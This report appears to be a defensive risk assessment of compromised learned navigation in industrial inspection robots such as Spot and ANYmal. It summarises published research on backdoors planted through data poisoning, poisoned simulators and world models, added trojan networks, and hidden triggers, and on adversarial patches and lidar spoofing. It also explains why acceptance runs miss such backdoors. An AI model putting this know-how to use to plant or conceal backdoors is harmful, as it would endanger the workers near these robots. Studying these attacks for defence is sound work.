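# Autonomous inspection robots on industrial sites: assessing the risk of injury from a compromised navigation model

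## Inspection robots and how they find their way

An autonomous inspection robot travels around an industrial site with nobody steering it and records the condition of the equipment. It takes temperatures, photographs gauges, records the noise of pumps and samples the air for gas. Power stations, steelworks, chemical plants, chip factories and offshore platforms use these robots for rounds that technicians would otherwise make on foot. Some walk on four legs, while others roll on wheels or tracks. Engineers once wrote every rule in the software that moves the robot by hand, but in many newer designs they train part of it on data or in simulation.

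If someone tampers with the robot's trained navigation software or feeds it misleading input, the robot may move in a way its operator did not intend, close to people at work. A risk assessment has to start by describing the robot, the people around it and the trained parts of its software.

### The robots and the people around them

Two of the best-documented inspection robots have four legs. Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, costs about $100,000 as a bare platform and up to $300,000 with sensors, according to the company's finance chief (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*). Customers in chip manufacturing, food and drink production and public safety use it to take equipment readings. ANYmal, made by the Swiss company ANYbotics, normally walks at 0.75 metres a second and has a range of about 2 km per charge, according to the specification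 in the company's *Meet ANYmal*. It carries six depth cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all round the robot.

The deployment figures come from the manufacturers and their customers. According to The Robot Report (2026), Boston Dynamics counted more than 2,000 Spot and Stretch robots combined in January; Stretch is a warehouse robot that moves boxes. Mugglehead, a news site, cites a company figure of about 2,000 for Spot alone. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless Stretch makes up a small part of the total, so 2,000 is best treated as a rough estimate of the Spot fleet. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports 200 ANYbotics robots in use. According to OE Digital, an offshore trade publication, ANYbotics claims more than 50 customers in power, metals and materials and over 120,000 autonomous inspections a month.

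Two Spot robots at the Singapore operations of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries have walked nearly 900 km and completed more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, by the companies' own count in International Business Times Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*. They work among pumps and pipes in the cramped spaces beneath the production floor. The companies also claim a mission success rate of 99%. These figures don't include the hours that the robots spend within reach of a person, which an injury estimate needs most.

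On 27 October 2026 ANYbotics announced the first customer deliveries of ANYmal X, a version of its ANYmal robot for places where gas or vapour could ignite (中村, 2026, *危険な現場へ、AIを連れていくには*). Its explosion protection does not cover hydrogen or acetylene areas. The first customers include the energy company Equinor and the ingredients maker DSM-Firmenich (MarineLink, *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy*). Equinor had earlier tested the robot for five weeks inside its gas processing plant at Kårstø in Norway (ANYbotics, *ANYmal X complete Five-Week Test Program at Equinor Lab*).

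Deliveries of ANYmal X bring learned software into areas where standard robots were not allowed until now. Moneycab's *ANYbotics beginnt Auslieferung von ANYmal X* reports that operators walk the inspection rounds there today in protective equipment, with portable gas detectors and entry permits. The robot uses the same steep stairs and narrow walkways, where a person has little room to step aside.

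These robots take over readings, but people still do the repairs. Maintenance crews visit the pumps and valves on the route, sometimes because the robot has reported a fault there, and so do contractors, some of whom will never have seen the robot before. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibits using the robot around children or other people who may not understand its dangers, unless the manuals provide otherwise. A contractor on a first shift who hasn't been briefed could well fit that description. In Automated Warehouse's *ANYbotics delivers 100th ANYmal quadruped robot*, ANYbotics said that autonomous inspection must be more dependable than remote control, and gave work at night and around people among its reasons.

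A robot also relies more on its own perception at a site that changes often than in a power station where the pipes stay put. For *Enhancing Worker Safety in Harbors Using Quadruped Robots*, Betta, Corongiu and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at three terminals in the port of Genoa and showed them a Spot robot. The tasks they proposed included checks for chemical leaks and fires among stored containers. Containers and vehicles there move so often that the researchers ruled out a fixed route and called for the robot to explore, map and plan as it goes.

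Wheeled and tracked robots cannot reach many of these places. Betta and colleagues rejected wheels because they need almost flat ground. In Automation World, a maker of legged robots, which is not a neutral source, says that stairs, gaps and loose cabling also limit tracks. When Chamorro (2024) described the security company Ascento's patrol robot, which combines wheels with legs, it could handle flat terrain and minor obstacles but not stairs. Chamorro's solution was a controller trained in simulation, so trained motion control is not limited to four-legged robots. The type of robot also affects what happens when the power goes off. A four-wheeled cart stays upright, but a walking robot may fall because it has actively controlled stability, meaning that its balance depends on continuous control.

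### One round, from stored map to motor command

The navigation stack is the software that turns sensor data into motor commands through mapping and planning. Learned navigation means any part of perception, route choice, obstacle avoidance or gait control whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. Only some parts of the stack are learned on Spot and ANYmal, and an assessor has to know which parts those are.

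Spot's rounds depend on a map that an operator records by driving the robot through the site. Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary* describes the map as a graph of waypoints, which are places the robot can go, and edges, which join them. According to the company's *Components of Navigation*, the software sets a waypoint about every 2 metres and stores a snapshot of the sensor readings there. Each edge holds the position of one waypoint relative to the next and instructions for travelling between them, such as a speed restriction or a stairs mode.

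Boston Dynamics documents all of this as ordinary programmed software. The map stays fixed after recording, and operators can load it onto other robots, so a mistake in the map recurs on every round and on every robot that uses it. The stairs mode turns the robot to face up the stairs and lowers its speed. If that instruction were missing from an edge in the map, the robot could start down a staircase facing the wrong way and too fast.

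According to ANYbotics' *ANYmal inspection solution capabilities*, ANYmal's mapping software, Pharos, combines lidar and depth-camera data and can cover a range of 4 km in a single pass. The manufacturer would need to confirm whether the mapping uses a trained model. Since a 2024 update, described in ANYbotics' *Release 24.07*, the robot has taken its environment data only from its navigation computer, and the separate locomotion computer no longer needs a synchronised copy. The data therefore needs protecting in only one place, but an assessor has no second copy to compare it with.

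Once a map is loaded, the robot needs to work out where it is. An operator can start Spot near a printed square marker that is already on the map. According to Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Localization*, the software then updates the position at least twice a second by comparing current sensor data with the stored snapshots and estimating how far the robot has walked. Darkness, bare surroundings and large changes to the site since the map was recorded make the position estimate worse. If the software's check indicates that the robot is lost, autonomous navigation stops until somebody sets the position again.

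As far as the company's documentation shows, this step is also programmed on Spot. Its worst failure is a wrong position that passes the check. The robot then follows the correct route from the wrong place, and may make a turn meant for a corridor at the top of a staircase. Developers can make the check stricter or more permissive for a single edge or a whole journey, so an assessor should ask for the settings in use.

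An operator or a scheduling program sets a destination, and Spot's software finds a sequence of edges leading there and keeps the robot within roughly a 3-metre corridor around the recorded path. Many industrial walkways are narrower than that, so the corridor alone does not keep people at a safe distance. A wrong route could take the robot through an area that a crew has closed for work. If an obstacle delays the robot too long, the software reports it as stuck, but Boston Dynamics warns that the robot keeps trying to return to its route. Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav and Robot Locomotion* lists the faults that can interrupt a journey, including a lost position, a fall, a failed lidar and a communication timeout. All the listed faults concern the robot's ability to finish the trip, and none indicates that a person is nearby.

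Some suppliers do without a stored map. FieldAI, which sells trained navigation models, claims that its models let Spot cross unknown or fast-changing areas without prior knowledge of them. If the claim holds, learned software makes decisions that a recorded path would otherwise constrain, so an error in that software can have a greater effect on where the robot goes.

Spot uses learned perception in local obstacle avoidance. McDonald and Yu, two robotics engineers at Boston Dynamics, also describe an older layer that relies on geometry. The software uses depth data from five stereo cameras in the body to build a 3D map of the surroundings and work out where the robot can step. This works well for walls and steep slopes, but thin wires may vanish when the software smooths the map, and glass may not register at all. A wheeled cart can look like a solid platform, then roll away when the robot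 steps on it. A ladder shows up as an obstacle, but its shape alone gives the planner no reason to avoid the space underneath.

To fill these gaps, the team added a visual foundation model, a large network that other developers had already trained on broad collections of images and text. It does open-set object detection, which means it marks every object in the camera image that matches a few words or a sample picture. Other software refines each object's outline and passes it to the path planner with a rule for how the robot should behave around it. The robot should keep clear of ladders and glass doors. It may step over a wire but not on it, and it may walk through a puddle if no other path is open. The feature arrived with Spot's 4.1 software in September 2024 (Oitzman, 2024, *Robot dog learns new tricks*), for robots with an added computer called Spot Core I/O. It covers carts, wires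 and ladders, and works alongside a function that tracks moving people and fork trucks.

The model can miss a hazard or detect one that isn't there. If it misses a cart, the robot may step on the cart and fall. If it misses a ladder, the robot may walk under someone working on it. A false detection makes the robot detour or stop, and a robot stopped on a narrow walkway is itself an obstruction. McDonald and Yu describe tuning to balance these errors, since too many restrictions leave the robot stuck and too few let it touch the hazard. They also say that performance data from customers informs later fine-tuning, so data from one site can affect the model that runs at another.

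ANYbotics also has a learned component at this step. *Safety first*, the notice for a company webinar, says that a "neural network trained controller" improves the robot's behaviour around obstacles. The notice is publicity and gives no test results. Before relying on the controller, an assessor needs to find out from the company which sensor data the network uses and whether any programmed limit restricts its output before it reaches the legs. A wrong output could steer the robot too close to a person or towards an edge while it is avoiding something else.

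Once the planner has settled a local path, the gait controller turns it into steps. Spot's controller used to run dozens of predictions in parallel in less than a millisecond, each with a different pattern of steps, and pick the one with the best score. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls with this method, but it used a lot of computing power, and engineers who changed the scoring to fix one kind of fall risked causing another. The company therefore gave part of the job to a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulator, over more than a million runs with random stairs, friction and rough ground. Training rewarded the network for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Spot now combines this network with the programmed controller, which still does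 the part of the work it handles well.

Boston Dynamics tests each new version of the network in simulation and then on a fleet of its own robots that runs more than 2,000 hours a week. Engineers recreate the robots' falls in simulation and retrain the network on them. The company then sends the finished network to customers in a software update.

ANYmal's gait also relies on reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method. ANYbotics' *ANYmal Product Update October 2023* (2023) describes how training uses the robot's close-range view of the terrain, and ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility Where AI Meets the Real World* says that better close-range perception lets the robot use steep, open grated stairs. On such stairs, a wrong output from the gait network misplaces a foot, and the robot may fall towards anyone below.

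In the last link, programmed low-level controllers turn the chosen step into commands for the motors. ANYmal has twelve motors in its legs. A motor carries out any valid command, regardless of which program issued it, and a wrong command can swing a leg into a bystander or drop the body. Spot can also physically exceed its normal top speed. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports a fully learned gait that drove the robot at over 5.2 metres a second, more than triple the maximum of the standard controller. The experiment needed a special licence for direct control of the joints. Even so, an assessor considering a compromised gait controller should not assume the catalogue speed unless something outside that controller enforces it.

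### Models that read gauges

Inspection robots also use trained models for tasks other than walking. The most prominent is AIVI-Learning, Boston Dynamics' visual inspection service, which reads pressure gauges, checks liquid levels in sight glasses and looks for puddles. Since 8 April 2026 it has run on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 for enrolled customers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act*). Customers reach it through the fleet software Orbit and Boston Dynamics' servers, according to The Robot Report. Boston Dynamics warns in its terms of sale that the output of its AI inspection software may be inaccurate and that customers should verify it independently before acting on it.

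A wrong gauge reading can hurt people, for instance if a plant keeps running with an unnoticed pressure fault. That harm would come through a maintenance decision based on the reading, which does not by itself move the robot. Abdullahi's article makes wider claims, including that the model lets robots navigate facilities and work out what to do next, and it describes a demonstration in which Spot walked a real dog on a leash. Neither the claims nor the demonstration shows that the inspection service steers Spot on a customer's site.

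The separation between inspection and navigation can disappear when a site connects its systems. Automation World's *Yokogawa Partners with Anybotics for Automated Industrial Inspections* describes robot management software that, once linked to plant controls, can use inspection data to issue instructions to robots. A false reading could then change where a robot goes. An assessor can check whether the two are separate by tracing each model's output to see whether it affects a robot's route, speed or leg movements.

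### Hazards, errors and compromise

Safety engineers give several everyday words narrow meanings. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot at the top of a staircase that people are using. Harm is injury or damage to health, such as a technician's broken wrist if the robot falls on them. A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury, such as keeping the robot below a set speed near a walkway. A protective stop is an automatic stop that a safety function triggers when it detects a person or a limit, such as when a laser scanner halts a wheeled robot because someone has stepped into its path. An emergency stop is one that a person triggers by hand.

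A compromise is a deliberate change to a model, its training, its inputs or its host computer that makes the robot move in a way its operator did not intend. Someone who relabels training pictures so that the hazard detector ignores ladders has compromised the robot, even if the robot does not walk under a ladder until months later.

A compromise differs from an accidental error in intent, though the robot may move the same way in both cases. For example, Spot finds its starting position from printed markers, which its software assumes are 146 mm square. Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Initialization* warns that a marker printed at another size makes the robot infer a wrong position. That is an accident if a clerk left the printer on "fit to page", but a compromised input if someone swapped the sheet on purpose. Likewise, a learned detector may miss a cable because the light is poor or because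 somebody trained it to.

The difference between an accidental fault and a deliberate one matters most when an assessor tries to estimate the risk numerically. Suppose that a robot falls by accident once in 500 hours of walking and spends 1% of those hours on stairs with someone below. If falls were evenly spread, one in a hundred would happen above a person, or one every 50,000 hours. Stairs probably raise the rate, but the assessor can correct for that using fleet records. No such calculation works for a compromise, because an attacker can choose the staircase and the moment. If an update gives every customer a gait network with an accidental weakness, some robots will fall as they meet difficult ground, and the manufacturer can collect data on the falls and retrain the network. A deliberate change can arrive in the same update and cause no falls until the attacker's chosen condition occurs.

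## Checking for compromise before the robot is delivered

An attacker may not need to visit the site to change how a robot moves. The supplier trains the navigation model long before delivery, often with data, simulators and ready-made networks from other companies. Someone with access to any of these may be able to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into the model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be an object, pattern or condition, such as a printed sheet on the floor.

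*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and lists backdoor threats to a robot's perception, planning and action. On Spot and ANYmal, the learned parts at risk include Spot's hazard detector and both robots' gait networks.

### Ways into the model

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by altering some of its training examples, a method researchers call data poisoning. The altered examples pair the trigger with the movement the attacker wants, while the network still learns ordinary navigation from the rest. Training data may come from contractors, public collections or customers' own robots. Where customers' data goes into a model, as with Spot's hazard detector, an assessor should ask how the supplier screens it.

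Much of the training happens in simulation, which gives an attacker other things to alter, such as the simulated camera images or the shapes of objects. Some developers also use a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's sensors would pick up after each movement. They can generate practice runs with it instead of programming a simulator or recording a real robot. If an attacker makes the world model predict wrongly, the navigation model learns from the wrong predictions.

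An attacker can also tamper with the navigation model after it has been trained. Someone who gets into the supplier's build or update system could attach an extra neural network to the controller, or replace the weight file, which holds the numbers that a network has learned. A single file replaced in a software update could affect many robots. A supplier may also unknowingly download a pretrained network that already contains a backdoor.

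### Why ordinary acceptance runs look normal

A policy is the trained function that turns sensor readings into a movement command. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, set two conditions for a backdoored policy. Let π₀ be a clean policy and π the backdoored one. The camera image is x, the other sensor readings are s, x′ is the same image with the trigger in it, and b is the command that the attacker chose. In slightly simplified notation, the conditions are:

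π(x, s) ≈ π₀(x, s)

π(x′, s) ≈ b

A compromised policy sends the robot nearly the same commands as a clean one unless the trigger is in view, in which case it sends the attacker's command. Programmed software between the policy and the motors can limit or change that command. The risk of injury therefore depends on the robot's actual movement, C(π(x′, s)), where C stands for that software.

In an acceptance run, the buyer checks that the robot performs as agreed before taking it over. If the trigger is absent, a robot with a well-made backdoor behaves normally and passes. Repeating the same round a hundred times doesn't help, because the trigger is still absent and the assessor doesn't know which object or condition to add.

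*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of the first condition. It compares the two policies' expected total reward, so individual commands may differ as long as the robot does its job equally well. If the reward counts only whether the robot reaches its goal without a collision, a robot that passes people at half a metre could score the same as one that passes at two metres. An acceptance test that counts only completed rounds would also miss this difference, so the assessor should ask for speeds and distances to people as well.

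### The TurtleBot3 study

Huang and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University ran the most relevant test for a mobile inspection robot, because they tried their backdoor on a real robot. They used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled research robot with a forward-facing camera and a lidar that scans about seven times a second. The policy received a reduced camera image and 36 of the 360 distances in each lidar scan. It had to drive the robot from a fixed starting point to a goal without hitting anything.

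The team trained the policy in a simulator, then moved it to the robot. The policy's commands passed through the robot's standard navigation software before reaching the wheels. This software limited speed, smoothed abrupt commands and used the full lidar scan to avoid collisions and brake in an emergency. The team left it on in every real-world run.

In the study's scenario, the attacker can alter a small share of the training data but has no access to the network's design, the reward or the control software. Once the robot is running, the attacker can alter only the camera image, by placing a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle. The lidar readings remain accurate. The attacker wants the robot to respond to the patch by turning left, turning right, stopping completely or driving straight towards the obstacle.

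The study measured how often the robot reached its goal without collision when no trigger was present (the clean success rate) and how often it did what the attacker chose when a trigger was present (the attack success rate). With 5% of the training steps poisoned, the attack success rate was 83.5%. The clean success rate was 89.1%, compared with 91.1% for an untampered policy.

The team also tried three earlier attacks, TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, which their developers had tested only in simulation. With the same share of poisoned steps, these attacks succeeded in 21.3% to 57.0% of runs on the real robot. All these figures are for policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The team then repeated the comparison with TRPO, a related method.

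| Attack used in training | PPO: clean success | PPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

A buyer running acceptance tests would see only the clean success rate. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the gap between 89.1% and 91.1% could be due to chance. Confirming a gap that small would take thousands of runs and an uncompromised copy of the policy for comparison.

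Poisoning more of the data made the attack stronger but also easier to notice. With 10% of the data poisoned, attack success rose to 88.7% and clean success fell to 87.3%. At 15%, attack success rose only slightly, to 89.4%, while clean success fell to 81.6%. An attacker who wants the compromised model to pass an acceptance test therefore has good reason to poison only a small share of the data.

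The policy received accurate lidar distances to the obstacle but still followed the patch in most runs, because it had been trained to. An assessor should not count a second sensor as an independent check if both sensors feed the same network.

The effect of the programmed control software is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues argue that speed limits, smoothing and collision avoidance weaken backdoors learned in simulation, and that this is one reason the earlier attacks did poorly on the robot. This is plausible because the software can block a sudden swerve or a drive into a wall. But the team never switched the software off on the real robot, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Vision clearly mattered too, since success fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when the team simplified the visual side of its own attack and kept the same control software. The low figures for the earlier attacks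 are therefore weak evidence that ordinary control software would protect people. In one triggered run shown in the paper, the robot drove forward into a collision with the software on.

The attack also seems to need more access than the attacker has in the scenario. There, the attacker can change only data, but the published procedure trains the policy towards a separate objective at the poisoned steps, which would also require some control over the training code. The assessor should therefore ask who can change the code, even if the supplier has good records of its data.

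The percentages do not apply to an industrial site. The robot drove indoors among static obstacles, with nobody crossing its path, and could not exceed 0.22 metres a second, less than a third of ANYmal's normal walking speed. An attack also counted as a success if the robot only stopped, so 83.5% is not a collision or injury rate.

### Poisoned data on robot arms

Other evidence of data poisoning on real hardware comes from industrial arms. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, altered five recorded demonstrations, a tenth of the set, and trained an arm to drop a part when it saw a trigger, which was an ordinary workshop object. They tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on two tasks each. The arms completed the task in 8 to 10 of 10 runs without the trigger and performed the attacker's movement in 8 to 10 of 10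 runs with it.

Ten runs per setting give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the result may not carry over to a patrol robot. The arm worked at a fixed table, with the trigger in view of an overhead camera. A patrol robot's camera would view the same object from changing distances and angles, perhaps with a pipe hiding half of it.

The attacker's choice of movement still matters because an arm's controller can cut short or reject a motion that exceeds its limits on speed, torque or force. The team therefore chose a wrong movement that stayed within those limits. A patrol robot that walks into a closed work area at its normal speed also stays within its speed limit.

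### Poisoned simulators and world models

Objects in a robot simulator usually have two shapes. The visual mesh determines how an object looks, and the collision mesh, which is usually simpler, determines what happens when something touches it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, changed only the collision meshes of objects that a robot arm learned to handle. In simulation, policies trained on these poisoned meshes picked up household objects about as often as clean policies, with average success rates of 89.09% and 88.57%. On a real arm with three 3D-printed objects, clean policies succeeded 93.33% of the time and poisoned ones 31.67%.

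Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no trigger. The policy works in the altered simulator but fails on the real object whenever the false shape matters. A few days of hardware trials would probably expose a drop of more than 60 points, but a supplier that tested only in simulation would see nothing wrong. The hardware tests that Boston Dynamics runs on its own fleet are therefore valuable evidence, provided they include the stairs and surfaces at the buyer's site.

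Xu and colleagues do not expect their attack to work on tasks that avoid contact, such as navigation. This seems right for route choice and obstacle avoidance. But a gait network learns from contact between simulated feet and ground, so a false stair edge could in principle teach it to place a foot badly. The team tested only robot arms, so an assessor should treat the risk to gait training as an open question.

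The way simulated objects are supplied gives attackers many opportunities to tamper with them. Outside contributors had supplied 2,268 of the 3,358 models in one simulator's public repository. The platforms' published review rules covered malware, copyright and file format, but not whether an object's two shapes matched.

World models could make poisoning harder to detect by inspecting the data. Rathbun and colleagues consider a company that sells recordings of robots under human control. The recordings show safe behaviour and would train a safe robot if used directly. But small changes to the video frames make a world model generate misleading practice runs from them. Someone who inspected only the recordings would find nothing alarming.

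The researchers used this to build a working backdoor in one simple simulated task, in which the policy had to get past a wall. They altered 5% of the starting states. Across five training runs, the resulting policies did the task as well as clean ones without the trigger, but consistently moved in the attacker's chosen direction when it was present. The attacker needed full access to the world model, which is realistic if the developer uses a public one.

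The researchers also tested a larger world model, which generates video from written instructions. They used simulated scenes with robot arms and did not go on to train a robot. Success varied from 0% to 100% depending on the object, the instructions and the camera position. Objects also appeared from nowhere in the generated videos, which made the videos too poor for training without a lot more work. The researchers describe the threat to realistic training pipelines as unverified.

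*When the World Lies* (2026) includes a benchmark task closer to the movement of a legged robot, a simulated four-legged walk. The paper reports a poisoned world model whose backdoor carried over to the policies that other developers trained with it. In the walking task, the trigger gave the attacker control of 8 of the 12 movement dimensions and cut the policy's score to 209.

That backdoor was not well hidden, because the walking score fell from 697 to 519, about a quarter, even without the trigger. A supplier with an earlier clean version would probably investigate such a drop, but one training its first model might attribute the low score to the difficulty of the task.

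### Tampered components and unusual triggers

A backdoor can also be a separate network added to a sound controller. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a wheeled stock-checking robot in a shop. Its main network set the speeds of the two wheels from the robot's position, heading and destination. The researchers added a smaller network that used the same inputs to produce a single number, and the software multiplied both wheel speeds by that number. The number was close to 1 almost everywhere, so the robot drove as usual. Inside a 20 by 20 cm square around the charging station, it changed to 0 in one version, which stopped the robot, and to 10 in another, which made it accelerate sharply.

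In this scenario, the attacker tampers with the model after training or through the update system, without needing to touch the robot. Checking the original training data would find nothing, since the main network is clean. A short acceptance run that ended before the robot went to recharge would also miss the change, and a full run at the supplier's premises might miss it too, because the map is different. The assessor can partly address this by including docking, every staircase and every parking position in the trial at the buyer's site. The attacker could still make the trigger narrower, for example by also requiring a certain heading or destination.

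The accelerating version was less well hidden than the stopping one. Outside the square, its average deviation was 0.034 on a scale where 1 is the full change from normal speed to ten times normal, which is an average error of roughly 30% of normal speed. Errors close to the edge of the square may account for much of this, but it suggests that a careless attempt could be detected from speed records. The experiment ran entirely in a simulator that applied the altered speeds directly to the robot's equations of motion. A real robot's motors could hardly reach ten times their normal speed, and a separate speed limiter might stop the robot long before that.

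The trigger can also be something that already belongs on the site. In 2024, He, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in software that follows written directions through a building (*Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*). A yoga ball, a wall painting or a door made it stop. The software moved between fixed viewpoints in scanned houses and did not control a physical robot. The attacker also had full control of training and poisoned 20% of the data, four times the share in the main TurtleBot3 test. The study is still a useful early example of a trigger that nobody would think to remove. The attacker needs only a photograph of something in the building, and could then publish the finished model for others to download.

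Some triggers don't involve the camera. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) describes a backdoor for a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, that responds to the pattern of pressure when the robot's feet cross a patch of dense terrain. The backdoor is in a planner built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and the trigger changes which target the planner selects. On an industrial site, a section of grating might in principle produce such a pattern. An assessor who reviews only images and written commands would miss this trigger, so the supplier's records should also cover the data from the robot's feet and joints.

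### Questions for the supplier

Since trial runs can't rule out a backdoor, the assessor has to find out how the supplier made the model. Methods for detecting and removing backdoors don't replace this information. The questions below apply separately to each learned part of the navigation stack, because a perception model and a gait network may come from different teams or companies.

- Who recorded the training data, and which parts came from contractors, public collections or customers' robots? The answer should identify each source and version. A statement that the data is "proprietary" doesn't reveal who could have altered it.
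- Who could change the data, the reward or the training code, and does the supplier keep a record of changes? Ask whether a second person reviews them.
- Which simulator did the supplier use, and where did its objects and terrain come from? For gait training, ask whether anyone compared the collision shapes of stairs, gratings and kerbs with their visible shapes. Automatic comparison is a weak check on its own: in tests by Xu and colleagues, each geometric measure missed at least six of nine poisoned objects when set to raise few false alarms.
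- Did a world model generate any of the training data? If so, the supplier should name the model and the source of the recordings that went into it, and explain how staff checked the generated runs.
- How did results on real robots compare with results in simulation? Ask for figures from surfaces like those on the buyer's site, and for an explanation of any large drop.
- Which networks started from someone else's weights? The supplier should give the exact version, the original publisher and the place of download. This question applies to Spot's hazard detector, for example.
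- Do the weight files on the delivered robot match the ones that the supplier tested? The supplier can show this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash rules out a later swap, but not a backdoor from training.
- Does the same check cover the rest of the control software? A hash of the main weight file would not reveal an extra network like the one that Younesi and colleagues added. The assessor needs a complete list of the components that can affect a motor command, with a hash for each.

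Some suppliers will refuse to answer for commercial reasons, and others won't know where an older dataset came from. In either case, the assessor should record that route of compromise as open and include it in the risk assessment, even if the robot performed well in acceptance runs.

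## Checking for compromise while the robot works

A robot with a sound model and complete supplier records can still be attacked on site. An attacker with no access to the model's training can place an object that the robot's software misreads, send false signals to its sensors, give it a harmful instruction or break into its computer.

### Objects and patterns in the scene

An adversarial input is something an attacker places in the scene or sends to a sensor to make an unaltered model make mistakes. One common form is a printed patch with a pattern that a computer has adjusted until a model misreads images containing it. Unlike the patch in the TurtleBot3 study, this kind works without tampering with the model's training.

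Most of the evidence from real robots comes from robot arms. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a printed patch made a real robot fail every task the researchers tried, although they had no access to its model. Moving the patch made no difference, but they checked this in only three trials. The printed patches in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also disrupted real robots handling objects. An attacker could choose which object's handling to disrupt by moving the same patch next to that object.

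A patrol robot is harder to attack with a patch because its view keeps changing. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) argues that the usual methods of preparing a patch for changes in size and angle don't cover the range of views a moving robot sees. The paper therefore proposes patches designed to work from many viewpoints and to look natural on an object.

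On Spot, a pattern like this would most plausibly affect the learned hazard detector, which uses a visual foundation model. Li and colleagues warn that systems built on shared vision networks inherit those networks' weaknesses. An attacker who could download the same network could prepare a pattern without going near a robot. The pattern would be most dangerous around hazards that Spot's geometric layer misses, such as thin wires.

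If the robot uses camera images to estimate its position, patches can also affect that estimate. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites earlier work in which patches disrupted camera-based localisation and mapping.

### False distances and positions

A lidar works from laser reflections, so a second laser aimed at the sensor can add points that look like a wall or erase points from real objects. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) did this to a moving ground vehicle. The attack, which involved no learned model, caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in each of three common localisation programs, which work out where a vehicle is by matching laser scans.

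The attacker needed a device beside the route and had to know the route and the type of lidar. Inspection robots repeat the same recorded path, so anyone who watches a few rounds can learn the route. An error of 4.2 metres is larger than Spot's roughly 3-metre corridor, and on a narrow walkway a much smaller error could make the robot turn in the wrong place.

The 2025 attack was limited because the vehicle relied on lidar alone and because the attack worked best in open areas, where the features useful for matching lay in one direction. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame both limits by shaping and moving the false points so that they pulled the position estimate steadily off course. In a real-world test among many buildings and other features, the new attack disrupted a program that combines lidar with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion. Earlier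 methods had no effect there. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that dense pipework protects a robot from false lidar points, although neither study tested Spot or ANYmal.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reviews attacks on other sensors, mostly from research on cars and drones. One, DoubleStar, creates false depth readings in stereo cameras at up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. False depth readings could in principle make Spot misplace its feet, but whether DoubleStar would work on Spot's cameras is an open question. Flat mirrors can also hide an obstacle from lidar or create a false one, and a monitor for stray laser signals would not detect them.

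False satellite signals matter less indoors, where robots usually navigate without them. On Spot, a swapped position marker is the more likely equivalent.

Gait controllers have their own weaknesses. Sabouri describes a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues in which small, carefully chosen disturbances made learned gait controllers fail, including controllers used on ANYmal. Combining altered commands, altered sensor readings and physical pushes succeeded where one type of disturbance alone did not. An outsider could push a robot, but would normally need access to its computer or control link to alter its commands.

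### When a second sensor helps

Many robots compare sensors to catch errors. The chance that a camera and a lidar both miss an obstacle is:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

Suppose that a robot's camera and lidar each miss an obstacle once in 100 passes. If they fail independently, both miss it once in 10,000 passes. But an attacker can make them fail together. Sabouri cites a simulation in which 3D-printed objects fooled camera and lidar at the same time in more than 90% of attempts. With such an object on the route, the chance that both miss it would be about 9 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000.

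A second sensor helps more when the attack affects only the first. In another study that Sabouri cites, combining camera and lidar kept the success rate of simple lidar attacks below 5%, but more sophisticated attacks on the tracking of distant objects still worked.

The way the software combines the sensors matters too. In the 2026 lidar study, the program that merged inertial readings with the false scans still produced a wrong position. The researchers then kept a separate position estimate from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which false laser points cannot alter. They compared it with the lidar-based estimate using the score

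D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂

where E₁ is the disagreement in direction, E₂ is the disagreement in speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the researchers set in simulation. A score above a threshold counted as an attack. The check detected false positions with over 90% accuracy, and the software then navigated by the inertial estimate until the attack ended.

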